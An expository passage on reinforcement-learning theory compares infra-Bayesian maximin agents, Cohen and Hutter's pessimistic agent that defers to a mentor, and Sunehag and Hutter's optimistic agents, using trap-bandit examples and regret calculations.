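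The figures in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* support the claim in its title only against Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior. Compared with the greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior, the infra-Bayesian agent does exactly as well in mostly risky worlds and far worse in mostly safe ones.

A Bayesian agent doesn't need a very accurate prior to be cautious here. If it gives "risky" probability α, it expects 0.7 − 10α from the better-paying arm and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the better-paying arm whenever α is above 0.04. A Bayesian agent that gave "safe" and "risky" equal probability would have made the same choices as the infra-Bayesian agent, but Aryal and colleagues didn't test one. Maximin's advantage is that it needs no probability for "risky", though somebody still has to include the risky worlds in the set.

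An agent that minimizes its maximum regret would be almost as cautious. Suppose it knows which arm pays better and takes that arm with probability q. For a single pull, its expected regret is 9.6q in a risky world and 0.4(1 − q) in a safe one. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.04, so the agent would take the better-paying arm only one time in 25.

The experiment also doesn't test Kosoy's reply to the critics, which relies on giving hypotheses weights. If "safe" and "risky" were separate weighted hypotheses, the infra-Bayesian agent would be a Bayesian agent in this bandit, and it could have the wrong prior too.

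The setting is also small, with only four possible worlds, and the agents know the size and probability of the catastrophe. The bandit has no states, so after a catastrophe the agent faces the same two arms as before. The dangerous arm can therefore cause a large loss, but it can't trap the agent the way the wrong first action does in heaven and hell.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses the worst case to keep an agent out of real traps. It cites Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's agent has adjustable pessimism and a mentor, such as a human, who can act on its behalf.

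The agent's hypotheses are ordinary environments, each with a weight that it updates by Bayes' rule. At every step it ranks them by weight and keeps the top ones until their total weight exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses

arg max_π min_ν V(π, ν | h)

where ν ranges over the environments it has kept. Suppose four environments have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps all but the last, and with β = 0.5 it keeps only the most likely one. The weights determine which environments it keeps, but an environment with weight 0.08 then has as much influence on the worst case as one with weight 0.60.

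A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so it learns about unfamiliar actions from the mentor. Before each action, it draws one environment and one model of the mentor's policy at random, according to their weights. It calculates the value of following that policy in that environment, and defers to the mentor if this exceeds its worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers 15% of the time when the difference is 0.3. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0.

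Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, apart from a difference that goes to zero. The probability that the agent defers to the mentor also goes to zero. As long as the mentor's policy seems better than its own, the agent keeps deferring often enough to learn the true value of the mentor's policy. Eventually all the environments it keeps assign the same value to that policy. Its worst-case estimate for copying the mentor is then accurate, so it never has to accept a lower value.

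Their other main theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be an event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, and let the agent's hypotheses include every environment that a program can compute within similar limits. Let μ_E be an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens, and then gives zero reward forever. With probability at least

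1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

the agent never causes E for the first time, where w(μ_E) is the initial weight of μ_E. Either the mentor causes it or it never happens. The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it.

The proof relies on μ_E and the true environment making the same predictions until E happens, which keeps the ratio of their weights the same. The true environment's weight is unlikely to fall far below its initial value, so the weight of μ_E is also unlikely to fall far below its own. If β is high enough, the agent therefore always keeps μ_E, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either takes an action with a positive worst-case value or defers to the mentor.

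Leike and Hutter used a similar environment in their dogmatic prior, where the threat of hell kept AIXI following a useless policy. Here the threat keeps the agent from doing anything unprecedented, and the mentor prevents it from getting stuck.

The protection can require extreme pessimism. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first. This can give the true environment, and μ_E with it, a much larger weight by the time the agent takes over. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If the first cure for a disease is as easy to recognise as the first disaster, the agent is about as unlikely to cause either one on its own.

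The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, no matter how high β is.

All these results assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor. They also assume that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. The theorem about the mentor gives no rate of convergence, and Cohen and Hutter have no efficient algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. Infra-Bayesian agents use the worst case to cope when the true environment isn't one of their hypotheses, rather than to avoid traps.

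### Optimists

Peter Sunehag and Hutter turned the rule around. Their agent assumes the best case, because an agent that expects good things from what it doesn't know will go and look. In the simplest version, which Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, describe, the agent has a finite list M of deterministic environments and follows

arg max_π max_{ν ∈ M} V(π, ν | h)

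An optimistic agent picks the environment in its set where it could achieve the highest value, and follows the best policy for it. If a percept contradicts that environment, the agent removes that environment from the set and picks again.

If the true environment is on the list, the agent behaves optimally from some point on. It can rule out only finitely many environments, so it eventually settles on one that its observations never contradict. From then on, it receives all the reward it expected in that environment. The true environment is still on the list and allows no more reward than that, so no policy could do better. The agent may still be wrong about actions it doesn't take, but these errors no longer reduce its reward.

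The agent can fall short of optimal only shortly before an environment is contradicted. If the discount weights shrink by a factor γ at every step, and values lie between 0 and 1, its value is within ε of the best possible value on all but at most

(|M| − 1) · ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ)

steps, where |M| is the number of environments. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is about 46 steps for each environment other than the true one.

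Optimism keeps the bird from giving up on the right lever too early, provided its list of environments is finite. Suppose the right lever starts working on one of ten possible dates or never. An optimistic bird tries it on each of those dates until it works, and after ten failures it returns to the left lever for good. But if every future date is possible, the list always includes an environment in which the right lever starts working on the next step. If the right lever never works, the bird then tries it forever and gets no reward, when the left lever would have given it one half each time.

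*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) handles infinite lists of environments by adding new ones gradually, as the agent resolves disagreements among those it already considers. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense on AIXI's list, at least when the discount weights shrink by a constant factor at each step.

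The bound grows in proportion to the number of environments, which is unavoidable in general. The 2015 paper improves it for environments that combine several "laws", which are incomplete models that predict some features of the next percept and leave the rest open. If a percept has 20 features, each permanently 0 or 1, there are about a million environments but only 40 laws, two for each feature. The agent can be wrong about at most 20 of the laws. With the same γ and ε, the bound falls from about 48 million steps to about 920.

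Environments that involve chance are harder to rule out, because the history may never strictly contradict a false one. The agent therefore drops an environment when the history's probability under it falls below a fraction z of the highest probability under any environment. With probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1), the agent never drops the true environment and eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best value. With 101 environments and z = 0.0001, this probability is at least 99%. For an agent that maximizes only its next reward, Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of errors larger than ε by a quantity proportional to |M|/ε², up to logarithmic factors. They conjecture a similar bound for agents that look further ahead.

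They also apply optimism to AIXI by giving it several universal mixtures, based on different universal computers, and having it act on whichever predicts the highest achievable reward. If one mixture is dogmatic, the agent can still act on another. The agent eventually does nearly as well as possible if every mixture gives the true environment positive weight and, from some point on, the highest of these predictions is never below the reward achievable in the true environment.

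Sunehag and Hutter justify optimism with axioms about bets. A maximin agent refuses both sides of the earlier bet at even odds. An optimist is willing to take either side, because each is favourable under some probability between 0.4 and 0.7. If someone could sell it both sides at once at slightly unfair prices, it would be certain to lose money. Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent faces one choice at a time, and that it may have to accept a bet to see the outcome. They think caution suits passive prediction, but that an agent has to take risks to learn how to act.

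### Exploration and safety

Adding environments to a set can only lower a policy's worst case and raise its best case. A larger set can therefore make a pessimist more cautious and an optimist more adventurous. If the set contains only one environment, both agents choose the best policy for it.

The trap bandit shows what this means for exploration. Suppose an agent already knows which arm pays better and gives "safe" a weight of 0.99 and "risky" a weight of 0.01. Suppose also that it keeps playing after a catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter's way of choosing the set gives different results for different values of β:

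| Agent | Loss in a safe world | Loss in a risky world |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin over both worlds | 0.4 per pull, forever | None |
| Optimist | None | About 960 in total, on average |
| Pessimist with β = 0.95 | None | About 960 in total, on average |
| Pessimist with β = 0.995 | 0.4 per pull until "risky" leaves its set | Depends on the mentor |

The optimist acts as if the world were safe until the first catastrophe, which takes 100 pulls on average if the world is risky. A loss of 1000 can't happen in a safe world, so the optimist then switches to the other arm and loses nothing more. The maximin agent never pulls the dangerous arm, so it never gets evidence that the world is safe. After 2,400 pulls in a safe world, it has lost as much as the optimist loses in a risky one, and its losses keep growing.

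With β = 0.95, the pessimist keeps only "safe" in its set and behaves like the optimist. With β = 0.995, it keeps both worlds and avoids the higher-reward arm, but the mentor can still pull that arm. Each pull without a catastrophe makes "risky" slightly less likely, and after about 70 of them "risky" drops out of the set. In a risky world, a mentor who didn't know the danger would have about an even chance of causing a catastrophe during those 70 pulls. The mentor takes on the risk of exploring, so the agent's safety depends on what the mentor already knows.

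An optimist's losses stay limited only if it can recover from its mistakes. Sunehag and Hutter point out that their error bounds compare an agent only with what is still possible, so an agent that destroys itself is counted as making no further errors. They suggest an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in at least one environment on its list, then choose optimistically among the rest. In the trap bandit, this agent would avoid the higher-reward arm forever, just as the maximin agent does. In heaven and hell, it would rule out both actions and then have to reconsider both.
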